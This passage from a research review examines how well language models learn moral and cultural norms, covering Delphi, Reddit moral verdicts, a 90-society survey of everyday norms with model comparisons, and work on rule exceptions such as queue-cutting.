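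### Delphi and its verdicts

Jiang and colleagues built the Norm Bank to train Delphi, a model that gives one moral verdict on any situation a user types in. Delphi labels an act good, bad or discretionary, and adds a short comment such as "It's rude". The researchers took an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained in common-sense reasoning and trained it on the Norm Bank for about three days. They released a public demo in October 2021, and a journal version of the paper followed in 2025.

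Delphi handled changes of context well for its time. It labeled ignoring a friend's phone call "rude", but labeled ignoring the call after a fight with the friend acceptable. On 259 situations that Jiang and colleagues made progressively more complicated, its accuracy was 88.7%, compared with at most 75.4% for GPT-3.

Delphi's headline accuracy was 92.8% on new examples from the Norm Bank, as judged by three people who voted on whether each of its comments was plausible. That is a lenient test where opinion is divided, since a fair-minded judge could find both "It's reasonable" and "It's tacky" plausible for the wedding. Delphi's answers matched the recorded label 80.4% of the time. Merging "good" with "discretionary" raised this to 93.5%, so about two-thirds of its errors were confusions between those two labels. Workers probably use them inconsistently too, since an action such as eating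 an apple can be both good for you and up to you.

Jiang and colleagues' own results suggest that ordinary pretraining teaches a model more about morality than they concluded. They thought it taught very little because GPT-3 did so much worse. When GPT-3 classified statements such as "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" as true or false, it was right 68% of the time without examples and 82% after seeing thirty. Thirty examples can show a model what kind of answer to give, but they can't teach it much about right and wrong, so GPT-3 must have learned more in pretraining than its score without examples suggested. The accuracy of later models on everyday norms also counts against Jiang and colleagues' conclusion.

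*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that social media users began posting examples of Delphi's flaws almost immediately. The developers then rewrote the website to stress that Delphi was only a research demo, and updated the software to block racist and sexist verdicts. Jiang and colleagues later listed many errors themselves. Delphi rated practising the drums as acceptable at 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and genocide as acceptable "if it creates jobs". No group of people is likely to hold these views. They are the model's own mistakes, and collecting more opinions about drums would help only by giving the model more training examples close to such cases.

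### Whose outlook Delphi learned

Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard questionnaires about moral outlook, reworded to suit its format. Its answers ranked personal autonomy above community and religion, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. They fully supported counting everyone's welfare equally, but rejected every proposal to harm someone for the greater good. Research has found roughly the same priorities among younger Americans, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's answers tend to reflect the views of the groups its annotators came from.

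That seems likely, though the probe was rough. Delphi agreed with every statement in one part of a questionnaire and with almost any rewording of them. To find any differences, Fraser and colleagues had to count how often it rejected statements mildly opposed to the originals, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history."

Pooling can also produce a set of verdicts that nobody holds. Suppose three people consider a broken commitment:

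| | Was it a promise? | Must such promises be kept? | Was breaking it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers to a set of questions can contradict each other even when each person's answers are consistent. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. A model that learned the most popular answer to each question separately would reproduce the contradiction, and more data from the same people would not remove it. Fraser and colleagues expected averaging over annotators to make Delphi's principles inconsistent in places, though their study can't separate this cause from ordinary errors.

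### Description and prescription

Zeerak Talat and others argued that Delphi turned a description of opinion into a prescription. Fraser and colleagues quote them as saying that the average of people's moral judgements often reflects the majority or the status quo and "is not inherently correct". Talat and others also objected that conflicting judgements cannot be combined into a coherent moral view.

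In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi reports what people think, as the World Values Survey has done since 1981, and that a survey doesn't endorse the opinions it reports. They said nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority. On inconsistency, they pointed out that moral philosophers also start from conflicting intuitions and try to reconcile them. They admitted, though, that Delphi does not resolve conflicts exactly as those philosophers' theories require.

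The comparison with a survey fits how Jiang and colleagues gathered their data, but it fits what users saw less well. A survey reports that 70% of respondents disapprove of something, whereas Delphi's output was "It's wrong", with no number or mention of respondents, so a reader could easily mistake it for moral advice. Jiang and colleagues list predicting a spread of moral opinions as an open question, and a model that did so would have a much better claim to be descriptive.

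Delphi's answers about human rights show how easily descriptions of the world can be confused with judgments about how it should be. Jiang and colleagues paired 38 rights with 213 social groups in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of these statements, most often those about poor or homeless people and people from countries in conflict. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%. Some of its disagreements with the first version may therefore have been descriptions of an unfair world.

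To reduce such errors, Jiang and colleagues collected about 200,000 new answers to questions that users had asked the demo, many about race or gender. At least three people answered each question, and the training data included their conflicting answers. The retrained model disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements. The improvement shows that carefully chosen data can correct some mistakes, although the model still gave only one verdict at a time.

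The dispute about prescription is mostly about how people should use such a model, and it does not count against learning norms from examples. But it suggests that learning a single verdict is a mistake when people disagree.

### Models and the Reddit vote

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven language models 10,826 posts from "Am I the Asshole" that, as far as they could tell, were too recent to be in the models' training data. They took the most upvoted comment as the community's verdict.

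GPT-4 agreed most closely with the community, with an alpha of 0.34. Raw accuracy would have been misleading because the community sided with the author in 76% of posts. A model that always did the same would be 76% accurate, but its alpha would be slightly below zero. Among the smaller models, Llama 2 blamed the author in 79% of posts, and Mistral rarely blamed just one side.

Random variation explains little of GPT-4's disagreement with Reddit, because GPT-4 agreed closely with itself when it judged the same posts twice (0.85). Some of the disagreement may come from missing an important detail. In one post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The top commenter blamed her because a delay could change her sister's life. Most of the models, including GPT-4, discussed whether people should help others face their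 fears and gave no weight to what the sister needed to buy. GPT-4 blamed neither sister, and someone who shared the commenter's values but overlooked the urgency might have done the same.

Lourie and colleagues had suspected the same problem in earlier models, which did much better on simple pairs of acts than on full stories. They suggested that the models had more trouble following the stories than learning basic moral judgements. All the models in the 2025 study date from 2024 or earlier, and current models probably follow such stories better.

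The models did better as a group. Sachdeva and van Nuenen counted how many of the seven gave each verdict and compared this with the share of comments that gave it. On average, the more models blamed the author, the more commenters did too, and the same was true of siding with the author. This suggests that disagreement between models carries some information about disagreement between people. But the result is for averages over many posts, so it doesn't show that this method can predict the vote on a particular post. Seven models are also a poor substitute for seven people because models share many errors.

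### Common sense without an answer key

The most direct test of whether models can predict how much people agree comes from research on common sense. In *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) used 4,407 statements that 2,046 people had judged, with about 23 people per statement. For each statement, people said whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would. Nobody decided in advance which answers were correct. Of the 21 people who judged "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed.

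Nguyen and colleagues first treated each of 34 models as one more respondent. A model scored well if it agreed with the majority and correctly predicted the majority's answer. The best model scored higher than 64.5% of people, but 24 of the 34 scored below the typical person.

They then treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as a prediction of the share of people who would. They used these shares to predict how much people would agree about each statement, and compared the predictions with how much people actually agreed. The correlation was 0.43 for the best model, which is a moderate success given that even a very good model could not have come close to 1. The small sample of 23 people limited the reliability of the human scores to 0.60.

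The method probably underestimates what the models had learned. A model's probability of saying "yes" reflects both how controversial it predicts a statement to be and how uncertain it is, two things Lourie and colleagues tried to separate. Post-training may also push these probabilities towards 0 or 1. Asking a model directly what percentage of people would agree might work better, much as Strimling and colleagues asked for average ratings. Their results don't show whether it would, because an average can hide a split. A rating of 4.5 on their scale could mean that everyone chose 4 or 5, or that half chose 0 and half chose 9.

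The statements were also a broad mixture, including facts and proverbs, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. A similar test on norms with current models would be more informative.

### Which conflicts more data would settle

More votes on the same case reduce the effect of slips and small samples. If a share p of people approve and n of them vote, the typical error in the measured share is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

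For a 70–30 split, the standard error is 16 percentage points with eight votes, the median in Scruples, and under 2 points with 800. People make slips even about grammar, as the human judgements in BLiMP showed. If slips are random, they will rarely change the majority verdict in a large sample. But more votes only bring the estimate closer to 70%; they don't remove the disagreement.

More detail about a case can resolve disagreement that comes from missing context. Suppose half the people who read about the wedding assume the friendship is over, and 95% of them approve of uninviting the guest. The other half assume the friendship continues, and only 45% of them approve. Overall, 70% approve, so a single verdict can match at most 70% of people. If the description said whether the friendship was over, the best verdict would be approval in the first case, matching 95% of people, and disapproval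 in the second, matching 55%. The ceiling would rise to an average of 75%. Much of the disagreement would remain, but a learner could tell that most of it was about the case where the friendship continues.

An experiment with a smaller version of Delphi suggests that detailed examples are worth collecting. Jiang and colleagues trained one copy only on simple situations, about 7% of the Norm Bank, and another on a random 1% that included situations with more context. The second copy did better with a seventh of the data. Ordinary text may provide even more context, because stories and complaints usually explain the circumstances at length.

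If people disagree because their values differ, collecting more verdicts will only measure the disagreement more precisely. To predict what a particular person thinks, a learner needs information about that person. Broad demographic facts may not be enough. Forbes and colleagues found that sex, education and living in a city had only small effects on workers' labels, although all the workers lived in the same country. What someone has said about other cases may be more useful, and *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* took this approach with 30 of the most active commenters on "Am I the Asshole". Text often contains clues about its author, since a reader can usually tell a sermon from a student newspaper, but a dataset that records verdicts without their authors loses those clues.

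## Whether text separates one society's norms from another's

Some norms differ from one society to another. In parts of Korea, people forbid all marriage between first cousins, while Saudi Arabia permits it. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, describes a more selective rule in parts of south India, where people may marry the child of their father's sister or mother's brother, but not the child of their father's brother or mother's sister. A learner that pooled writing from all these places would learn a rule about cousin marriage that fits none of them. To avoid this, it has to identify which society each passage is about.

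### Ninety societies and 150 scenarios

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario paired one of 15 behaviours, such as eating, crying or swearing, with one of 10 situations, such as a funeral, a job interview or a public park. The study measured a society's norm for each scenario by the average rating there, usually from about 54 people.

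Societies mostly agreed in their ratings, which varied far more between situations than between societies. People also agreed about why someone might object. Participants said whether a person who disapproved of a scenario would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. They chose vulgar for kissing in a job interview, inconsiderate for laughing out loud in a library, and lacking in sense for reading a newspaper at the movies. The researchers split the societies in half by their moral values, and the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense.

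Societies differed more in how much weight they gave these concerns. To measure this, the survey asked people to choose between two wrongs, such as causing someone pain and being disloyal to kin. Societies where people cared more about harm to individuals than about loyalty, authority and purity scored high on "individualistic morality". Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

The researchers then fitted an equation to the ratings. Leaving out the terms for particular situations and for each person's own views, age and gender, it is

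rating = usual rating of the behaviour + 0.28 × M + 0.04 × M × V − 0.09 × M × I

where M is the society's score, and V and I are how much more vulgar and inconsiderate the behaviour is than average. The published coefficients suggest that V and I are in standard deviations. The scores for Sweden and Ethiopia differ by 3.2, so for an average behaviour the equation predicts a Swedish rating 3.2 × 0.28, or about 0.9 points, above the Ethiopian one. For a behaviour one standard deviation more vulgar than average, the predicted gap grows to about 1.0. For one that is equally inconsiderate instead, it shrinks to about 0.6, because Swedes are more permissive in general but care more about bothering other people.

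*Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into a theory called the Moral Flavours Model. It predicts a norm from how much moral concern a behaviour evokes, what type of concern it is (its flavour), and how sensitive the society is to each type (its taste). For example, according to *Outraged by Queue-Jumping?*, a press report on the theory, societies that are more sensitive to loyalty, authority and purity judge kissing on the pavement more harshly, while those more sensitive to harm and fairness disapprove more of loud music in restaurants.

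The Moral Flavours Model accounts for 76% of the variation in norms about 19 contentious behaviours, such as euthanasia, across 42 societies. It accounts for 88% of the variation in norms about 150 everyday scenarios across 90 societies, but this doesn't mean it explains 88% of the differences between societies. Most of the variation in the everyday ratings is between scenarios, so someone who knew only each scenario's worldwide average would already account for much of it.

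Still, the differences are orderly, which should make them much easier to learn. The survey has 13,500 combinations of society and scenario, and hardly anyone has written about most of them, such as bargaining on a bus in Rwanda. But a learner could estimate them all from one score for each society, plus a usual rating and three concerns for each scenario, 690 numbers in all. The concerns are nearly the same everywhere, so a learner could pick them up from any country's text. A society's score also correlated strongly with attitudes people often write about, at −0.83 with the strength of religious belief and 0.90 with acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. Across 71 societies, the score alone accounted for 57% of the differences in how permissive norms were overall.

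### Four models on ninety societies

In 2026, Eriksson and colleagues tested how well language models could reproduce these differences. They gave each model a society and a scenario and asked it to estimate the average rating people there would give. They tested GPT-5 first, then registered their predictions before repeating the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They scored each model in two directions. Within each society, they correlated the model's estimates with the survey's ratings across the 150 scenarios. Then, for each scenario, they did the same across societies. They also calculated compression, which compares how widely the model and the survey spread societies apart:

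compression = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies / standard deviation of the survey's ratings across societies

| Model | Correlation across scenarios | Correlation across societies | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The models distinguished acceptable behaviours from unacceptable ones, as they did in the studies of Americans. They were much worse at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, and they estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this. Perfect estimates would still have correlated with the survey results at about 0.90 across societies, and correcting for sampling error raises the ratio of estimated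 to measured differences only to between 0.47 and 0.54.

Compression sounds like a mistake, but some compression is sensible for a learner that knows little. Someone with only a vague idea of which societies are strict should keep their estimates close to the worldwide average. To see how close, suppose that the real differences between societies have a standard deviation of 1, the model's have a standard deviation of k, and the two correlate at r. Then the model's average squared error about the differences is

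1 + k² − 2rk

A learner that gave the correct worldwide average for every society would have an error of 1. The error is smallest when the compression, k, equals the correlation, r, so a model with a correlation of 0.27 should have a compression of 0.27. All four models had a compression well above that. Their answers differed less between societies than the survey's did, but more than their low correlations justified.

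Putting each model's averages into this formula gives a rough idea of how much its knowledge of societies helped. The error is about 0.98 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, about 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So naming the society gave the first three models almost no advantage over knowing the worldwide average. The weak correlations are a more serious problem than the compression, because spreading the estimates out without improving the correlations would increase the error.

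Within a society, the same models exaggerate differences between scenarios, spreading their ratings 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did. A general tendency toward middling answers therefore can't explain the compression.

When no society was named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. Yet the actual American ratings were not especially close to these defaults, ranking between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. The defaults seem to reflect the models' estimates of American norms more than Americans' actual ratings.

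### How far to trust the survey

The survey did not use representative samples. In the average society, 70% of participants were students, and the average age was 28. Some averages come from very few people, and one comes from a single person. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia did not allow questions about kissing, and Kuwait also excluded flirting, so the survey lacks data from these countries on some of the norms where they may differ most from others.

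The survey's samples are unlikely to explain most of the models' low scores. A model's estimates could match the norms of ordinary Algerians and still score low because Algerian students answered the survey. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5 about university students and comparing its estimates with students' ratings. The average correlation across societies was 0.30, hardly better than the 0.28 for questions about people in general. The survey's figures on religious belief and on attitudes to gender and divorce also correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys.

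People in different societies may also use rating scales differently. If people in one place avoid the ends of the scale, the survey will show differences that have nothing to do with norms and that models couldn't learn from text about manners. This could account for some of the errors, but it doesn't easily explain why models did so much better on some behaviours than others, since the same people rated all the behaviours on the same scale.

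Stronger models have also appeared since, and they may do better, though later releases are not always better. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below GPT-5 in this test, perhaps because only GPT-5 reasoned before answering.

### Why kissing is easier than talking

GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The four models did well and badly on much the same behaviours. They were better at telling societies apart on behaviours that people more often called vulgar, even after allowing for how much societies differed.

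Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers discuss norms about vulgarity more openly, which would be a form of reporting bias. For example, guidebooks warn tourists about kissing in public in some countries, but few mention where it is rude to talk on a bus. However, nobody counted the passages about each kind of norm, and the researchers call their explanation provisional because it rests on 15 behaviours.

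The survey suggests another possible reason. Only 9% of the variation in whether people find something vulgar depends on the situation rather than the behaviour, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. A model that has learned that a society disapproves of kissing in parks can therefore guess that it also disapproves of kissing on buses, but learning where people may read a newspaper requires evidence about many separate situations. A model may also be able to guess a society's attitude to kissing from how religious that society is.

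These explanations make different predictions. If open discussion is what matters, models should do well on any difference that people often write about, including differences in norms about talking. If the structure of the norm is what matters, they should do well on vulgar behaviour even in societies that rarely appear in their training text. The second prediction would be easier to test, because researchers can estimate how often a public corpus mentions each society.

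Estimates were also more accurate for richer and more developed societies, which could be because more text is available about them. But most of that advantage disappears after accounting for two features of the norms. Developed societies tended to have less unusual norms and to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Both features make a society's norms easier to predict when a model has no information specific to that society.

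### Languages and societies

English text about Turkey is a small and selective part of what people write about Turkish life, so asking a model in Turkish might give it access to better evidence. Eriksson and colleagues tried this with 30 scenarios in 16 societies. It raised the average correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 and restored 22% to 69% of the missing variation.

Estimates that varied more between societies were not always more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, compression rose from 0.41 to 0.82, bringing the spread of its estimates close to the survey's, but the correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. By the formula above, its error about the differences between societies rose from about 0.97 to 1.2. Part of the extra spread may come from how a language affects a model's use of the scale. When Eriksson and colleagues asked Claude about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey all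 in the same language other than English, its estimates for the four still usually varied more than they had in English.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a good test of whether a model responds to the society or just to the language, because participants in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Eriksson and colleagues compared each model's estimated differences between the two countries with the surveyed differences. A slope of 1 would mean that a model recovered the differences in full, and a slope of 0 that its estimates were unrelated to them. The slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so none of the models could distinguish the two societies. Arabic writing comes from more than twenty countries, and a sentence about manners at a café rarely identifies the country.

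A language might still carry traces of the societies that speak it, even when nobody mentions a country. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested this for norms that depend on whether institutions work. Evading tax looks worse where taxes pay for schools than where officials steal them, so people who live with corruption may write about evasion more leniently. Powdthavee asked six models moral questions in nine languages, from Danish, spoken in a country with very little perceived corruption, to Bengali.

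In the first study, the questions named the institution directly, for example asking whether it is acceptable to pay an official informally to get a permit. The models' answers differed no more between languages on these questions than on control questions about friends and fairness. Powdthavee suspected that words like "official" had triggered a standard response from the models' safety training, and ran a second study with vaguer stories. This time the answers differed more between languages than on the control questions. But the main comparison planned in advance, between the vague and the explicit stories, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

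Languages from countries with more similar institutions should also have produced more similar answers. Across all nine languages, the correlation was only 0.16 and not significant. Powdthavee found a clearer relationship after excluding Chinese, because other research shows that models give unusually Western answers in Chinese. The exclusion may be justified, but Powdthavee chose it after seeing the results, and it removes 8 of the 36 language pairs. The most lenient answers were also in Hindi rather than Bengali, the language of the country with the worst corruption score. These results are weak evidence that languages carry institutional experience, and they concern a narrow set of norms.

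### Norms twenty years ago

Text mixes periods as well as places, so a model trained on novels from the 1950s and posts from last year has to learn when each norm applied. The survey team compared their ratings with those from an earlier study, conducted between 2000 and 2003, that covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the same societies. The changes were small but very similar across societies. Crying became 0.56 points more acceptable on average and listening to music on headphones 0.48, while flirting became 0.34 points less acceptable and arguing 0.31.

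People became stricter about vulgar behaviour, although the researchers had expected them to become more tolerant of it as values became more individualistic.

To see whether models knew about these changes, Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate each rating for the present and for twenty years earlier. They then correlated the estimated changes with the measured ones, with and without the headphones scenarios:

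| Model | All 120 scenarios | Without headphones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.35 |

GPT-5's and Claude's answers apparently reflected little of the change in norms beyond headphones having become normal. Gemini did better, getting the direction of change right in 65% of scenarios, compared with 56% from always guessing that norms had loosened. It still greatly underestimated the size of the changes. The two surveys questioned different people with somewhat different questionnaires, so some of the measured change may not be real, and a perfect score was impossible.

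Gemini's result shows that a model can learn something about how norms change. People seldom say that a norm has changed, but texts from different years provide evidence of it. For example, complaints about headphones became rarer over the years.

### Knowing a culture and using the knowledge

Eriksson and colleagues warn that their results have two possible explanations. The models may have learned little about particular societies, or they may have learned more than their single-number answers show. The training text could be the cause only in the first case.

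Older research suggested that models tend to give generic answers. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 to identify norms in stories from different cultures, and found that its answers were not necessarily wrong but were much less specific to the culture. NormAd, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can judge if behaviour is acceptable in etiquette situations from 75 countries, and varies how specifically the question describes the relevant norm. Models struggled when the norm was left implicit. A model may do well when the question spells out a rule, because it then only has to check whether the story fits the rule.

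Newer work separates knowing about a culture from using that knowledge. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations containing hints about a user's country, such as a mention of buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac. The user then asked about a picture, for instance what temperature it showed. With two hints, models named the user's country almost perfectly but often answered in the wrong units. When told to work out the country before answering, they chose the right units about as often as they identified the country. Larger models had a smaller gap between identifying the country and using the right units.

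Units are a much easier case than norms, since everyone in France uses Celsius and no one has to weigh competing considerations. If models fail to use what they know about units, they may well do the same with norms. But most models had less trouble with units once the user stated their country, and the prompts in the test on the 90 societies named the society. Such failures can therefore explain only a small part of the results of that test.

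Rewording the question for the 90 societies did not help much either. Asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was, or using a scale from 0 to 100, left the correlations across societies at about 0.2 to 0.3. A better way to test whether the models had learned more than their answers showed would be to ask a model first to describe a society's values and the concerns a behaviour raises, and then to combine them as the survey's equation does. A sharp rise in the correlations would show that the models already had the knowledge.

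An experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, comes close to this. One model writes down the norms that apply to a user's question, and another uses them to answer. For a question about sunscreen in a country with strict dress norms, the first might point out that visitors should cover up, and the second would then add advice about clothing. The researchers tested this on 483 questions about different cultures, and counted how often an answer reflected at least one of the norms that the benchmark listed as relevant:

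| How a small model answered | Answers reflecting a listed norm |
|---|---|
| Directly | 52% |
| After reasoning step by step | 58% |
| With norms from a larger, untrained model | 73% |
| With norms from the same larger model after training | 77% |
| With norms from Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% |

Reasoning alone helped the small model (4 billion parameters) only a little, so its main problem was probably not knowing the norms. The larger model (9 billion) knew many of them before Zhang and colleagues gave it special training, and Claude Opus 5.5 knew more. This suggests that pretraining bigger models on more text teaches them norms specific to a society. However, a model that lists several norms has more chances to match one on the benchmark's list. When the researchers instead measured the share of norms in each answer that matched the list, the trained model scored 53% and Claude scored 49%.

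These tests also use norms already written down, often in guides for travellers. The survey of 90 societies covered behaviour like resting at a restaurant, which such guides rarely mention. A model could answer correctly about every rule in the guides and still do badly on the survey.

### Learning norms from the people who hold them

Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, gave language models a chance to learn norms as people who move abroad often do, by getting them wrong and noticing how others react. Small open models talked with a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. Each model had to get something from the character, who would agree only if the model followed a local norm that nobody had explained. The larger model that played the character also scored the learner's conduct as −1, 0 or 1.

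In the most successful version, the learner reread each conversation and its score, then wrote down any norms it inferred, such as presenting a business card with both hands. It could look these up in similar situations. Without the notes, the best of the six models scored 0.13 on average. With them, it scored 0.19 in the first round and 0.34 in later rounds. All six models scored higher in later rounds than in the first, but four gained less than 0.16 points, and the two Llama models still scored slightly below zero.

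Some of this improvement came from repeating the same situations. The researchers also gave two of the models new situations from the same cultures, and the notes raised their scores by 0.12 and 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. These gains are small, but they suggest that some of what the models wrote down applied beyond the original situations.

The models scored highest with characters from New Zealand and lowest with those from China and Japan. But the norms they wrote down for China and France matched the real ones more closely than those for New Zealand did, which counts against one possible explanation for the scores, that the models know English-speaking cultures better. Larger and smaller models of the same family mostly wrote down the norms equally well, but the larger ones followed them better. As with units of measurement, how well a model knew a norm did not always match how well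 it acted on it.

One language model played both the local characters and the judge, and another had written the scenarios from lists of norms that people had compiled, so the experiment does not test learning from people. The learner could pick up only what those two models had learned in training or been given as input. If they portray Japan too simply, the learner will acquire the same simplified picture.

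A follow-up with only 15 scenarios avoids some of this problem by using norms that no society holds, such as a rule that people must always show respect to children instead of to their elders. Pretraining did not help with these norms and may have got in the way. The best model scored −0.42 without notes and −0.03 with them. The second score is still slightly negative, but the model had moved some way towards norms that contradict almost everything it had read. Feedback from people who live in Algeria and Saudi Arabia may be a better source of evidence than more text for norms that people there know but seldom write about.

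## Whether learned norms hold in rare situations

Some rare situations call for a justified exception to a familiar rule, as when someone about to faint goes to the front of a queue. Others combine familiar facts in a way that nobody has written about. Others are so new that people have not yet agreed on a norm.

Average accuracy says little about how a model handles any of these. If a share r of cases are rare, then

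overall accuracy = (1 − r) × accuracy on common cases + r × accuracy on rare cases

Suppose 2% of cases are rare, and a model judges about 95% of the common ones correctly. Its overall score is 95% if it does equally well on the rare cases and 93.7% if it gets only 30% of them right, a difference of 1.3 points that is easy to overlook. Testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict roughly how often new kinds of case will turn up, but not whether a model will judge them correctly. They also tend to leave out cases for which people have no norm, because those cases have no answer key.

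### When people may cut in line

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, collected 148 short cases in which someone might be justified in breaking a rule. They called the collection MoralExceptQA. It covers cutting in line, interfering with other people's property, and an invented summer-camp rule against "cannonballing", or jumping into the pool with a big splash. Americans said whether breaking the rule would be acceptable in each case:

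| Case | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Skipping a queue because one's flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| Ordering without waiting because one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| Breaking all of a neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| Painting over a neighbour's mural because a stranger will otherwise kill one's son | 87% |
| Making a big splash, when the rule protects art by the pool | 32% |
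| Jumping in to escape a bee, when the rule protects children from noise | 70% |

The queue cases come from an earlier study with 403 participants and are set in a deli, a bathroom, an airport and a classroom. They vary in how long the person cutting in would delay everyone else, how badly off that person would be if they had to wait, and whether cutting in would defeat the purpose of the queue. For example, a customer who returns with a rotten apple has already waited for a good one. Someone who thinks they left a jacket in the bathroom does not want to use the toilet, so they are not taking anyone's turn.

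A model that applied the rules without exceptions would still score 80% on the property cases, because a majority of people approved of breaking the rule in only a fifth of them. It would score 50% on the queue cases, because Jin and colleagues included as many exceptions as ordinary cases.

The cannonball cases are the hardest to answer from memory, because the rule is invented. One child in the table makes a big splash but hardly any noise. Her splash could damage the art, but her jump would do no harm if the rule were meant to prevent noise. A model can only get both cases right by taking into account what the rule is for, as with Fuller's truck in the park.

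### Rules as shortcuts to agreement

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how people handle exceptions to rules. Contractualism is the view that people should do what everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Negotiating every decision would take too long, so people use shortcuts. One shortcut is to follow a rule based on an agreement that suits most cases. When a case is unusual, people can instead imagine what those affected would agree to. When the stakes are high or the problem is new, they can actually ask them.

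Levine and colleagues suggest measuring how good an agreement x is by multiplying the gains it brings to each of the N people affected:

mutual benefit = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Δu₁(x) is how much better off the first person is than without the agreement. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero.

Suppose ten people are queuing at a deli, and each takes a minute to serve. If the last person goes to the front, they save nine minutes and the other nine each wait a minute longer, so the total waiting time stays the same. If everyone could do this whenever they liked, customers would gain nothing on average, so they would have no reason to agree to it. The traveller whose flight leaves in three hours is in roughly this position.

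Suppose that on any visit a customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of urgently needing sugar, and that waiting would then be as bad as 2,000 minutes of ordinary queuing. An exception for such emergencies is worth 2,000/1,000, or 2 minutes of queuing, to each customer per visit. It lengthens each customer's wait by at most 9/1,000 of a minute on average, or about half a second, because one of the other nine may need to go first. Every customer gains on average, so they should all agree to the exception.

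This result depends on treating the agreement as a general policy, because the nine people in the queue today each lose a minute and get nothing in return. It also depends on how broad the policy is. Customers who know they do not have diabetes gain nothing from an exception for diabetics alone, but they might gain from one for all medical emergencies. Most of the 88% who approved presumably do not have diabetes. They may have been thinking of emergencies in general, or they may simply have cared about the diabetic customer, which the calculation does not include.

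Thinking a case through also takes effort. Levine and colleagues propose choosing the method m, such as applying a rule or imagining a negotiation, that maximises

expected mutual benefit of the result − cost of using m

For example, suppose applying the queue rule takes no effort, thinking a request through takes one unit of effort and always gives the right answer, and a wrong answer is as bad as spending 50 units of effort. If the rule is wrong for one request in a hundred, thinking avoids an average loss of only 0.5 units, so applying the rule is better. But if a customer is shaking and mentions insulin, the chance that the rule is wrong might rise to one in two. Thinking then avoids an average loss of 25 units and is well worth the effort.

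If this theory is roughly right, a model could judge the deli case correctly even if nobody had ever written about one like it. It would need to know what queues are for, what low blood sugar does to people, and how much people mind waiting a minute. People write about all of these, but the model would also have to notice that the customer was shaking.

### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models identify morally relevant facts. Six models and a group of non-experts read short stories. For each story, they listed up to five morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, recommended an action and said what further information would help. Other people then compared the answers in pairs and judged which was better on each of these five tasks.

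The first experiment used 12 stories from published datasets. In one, a technology reviewer has to decide whether to criticise a company's new product, which may harm users. Criticism could damage the company's reputation, while silence would preserve the reviewer's relationship with the company. These points are all stated in the text, so a reader could make a good list of relevant features by copying them out.

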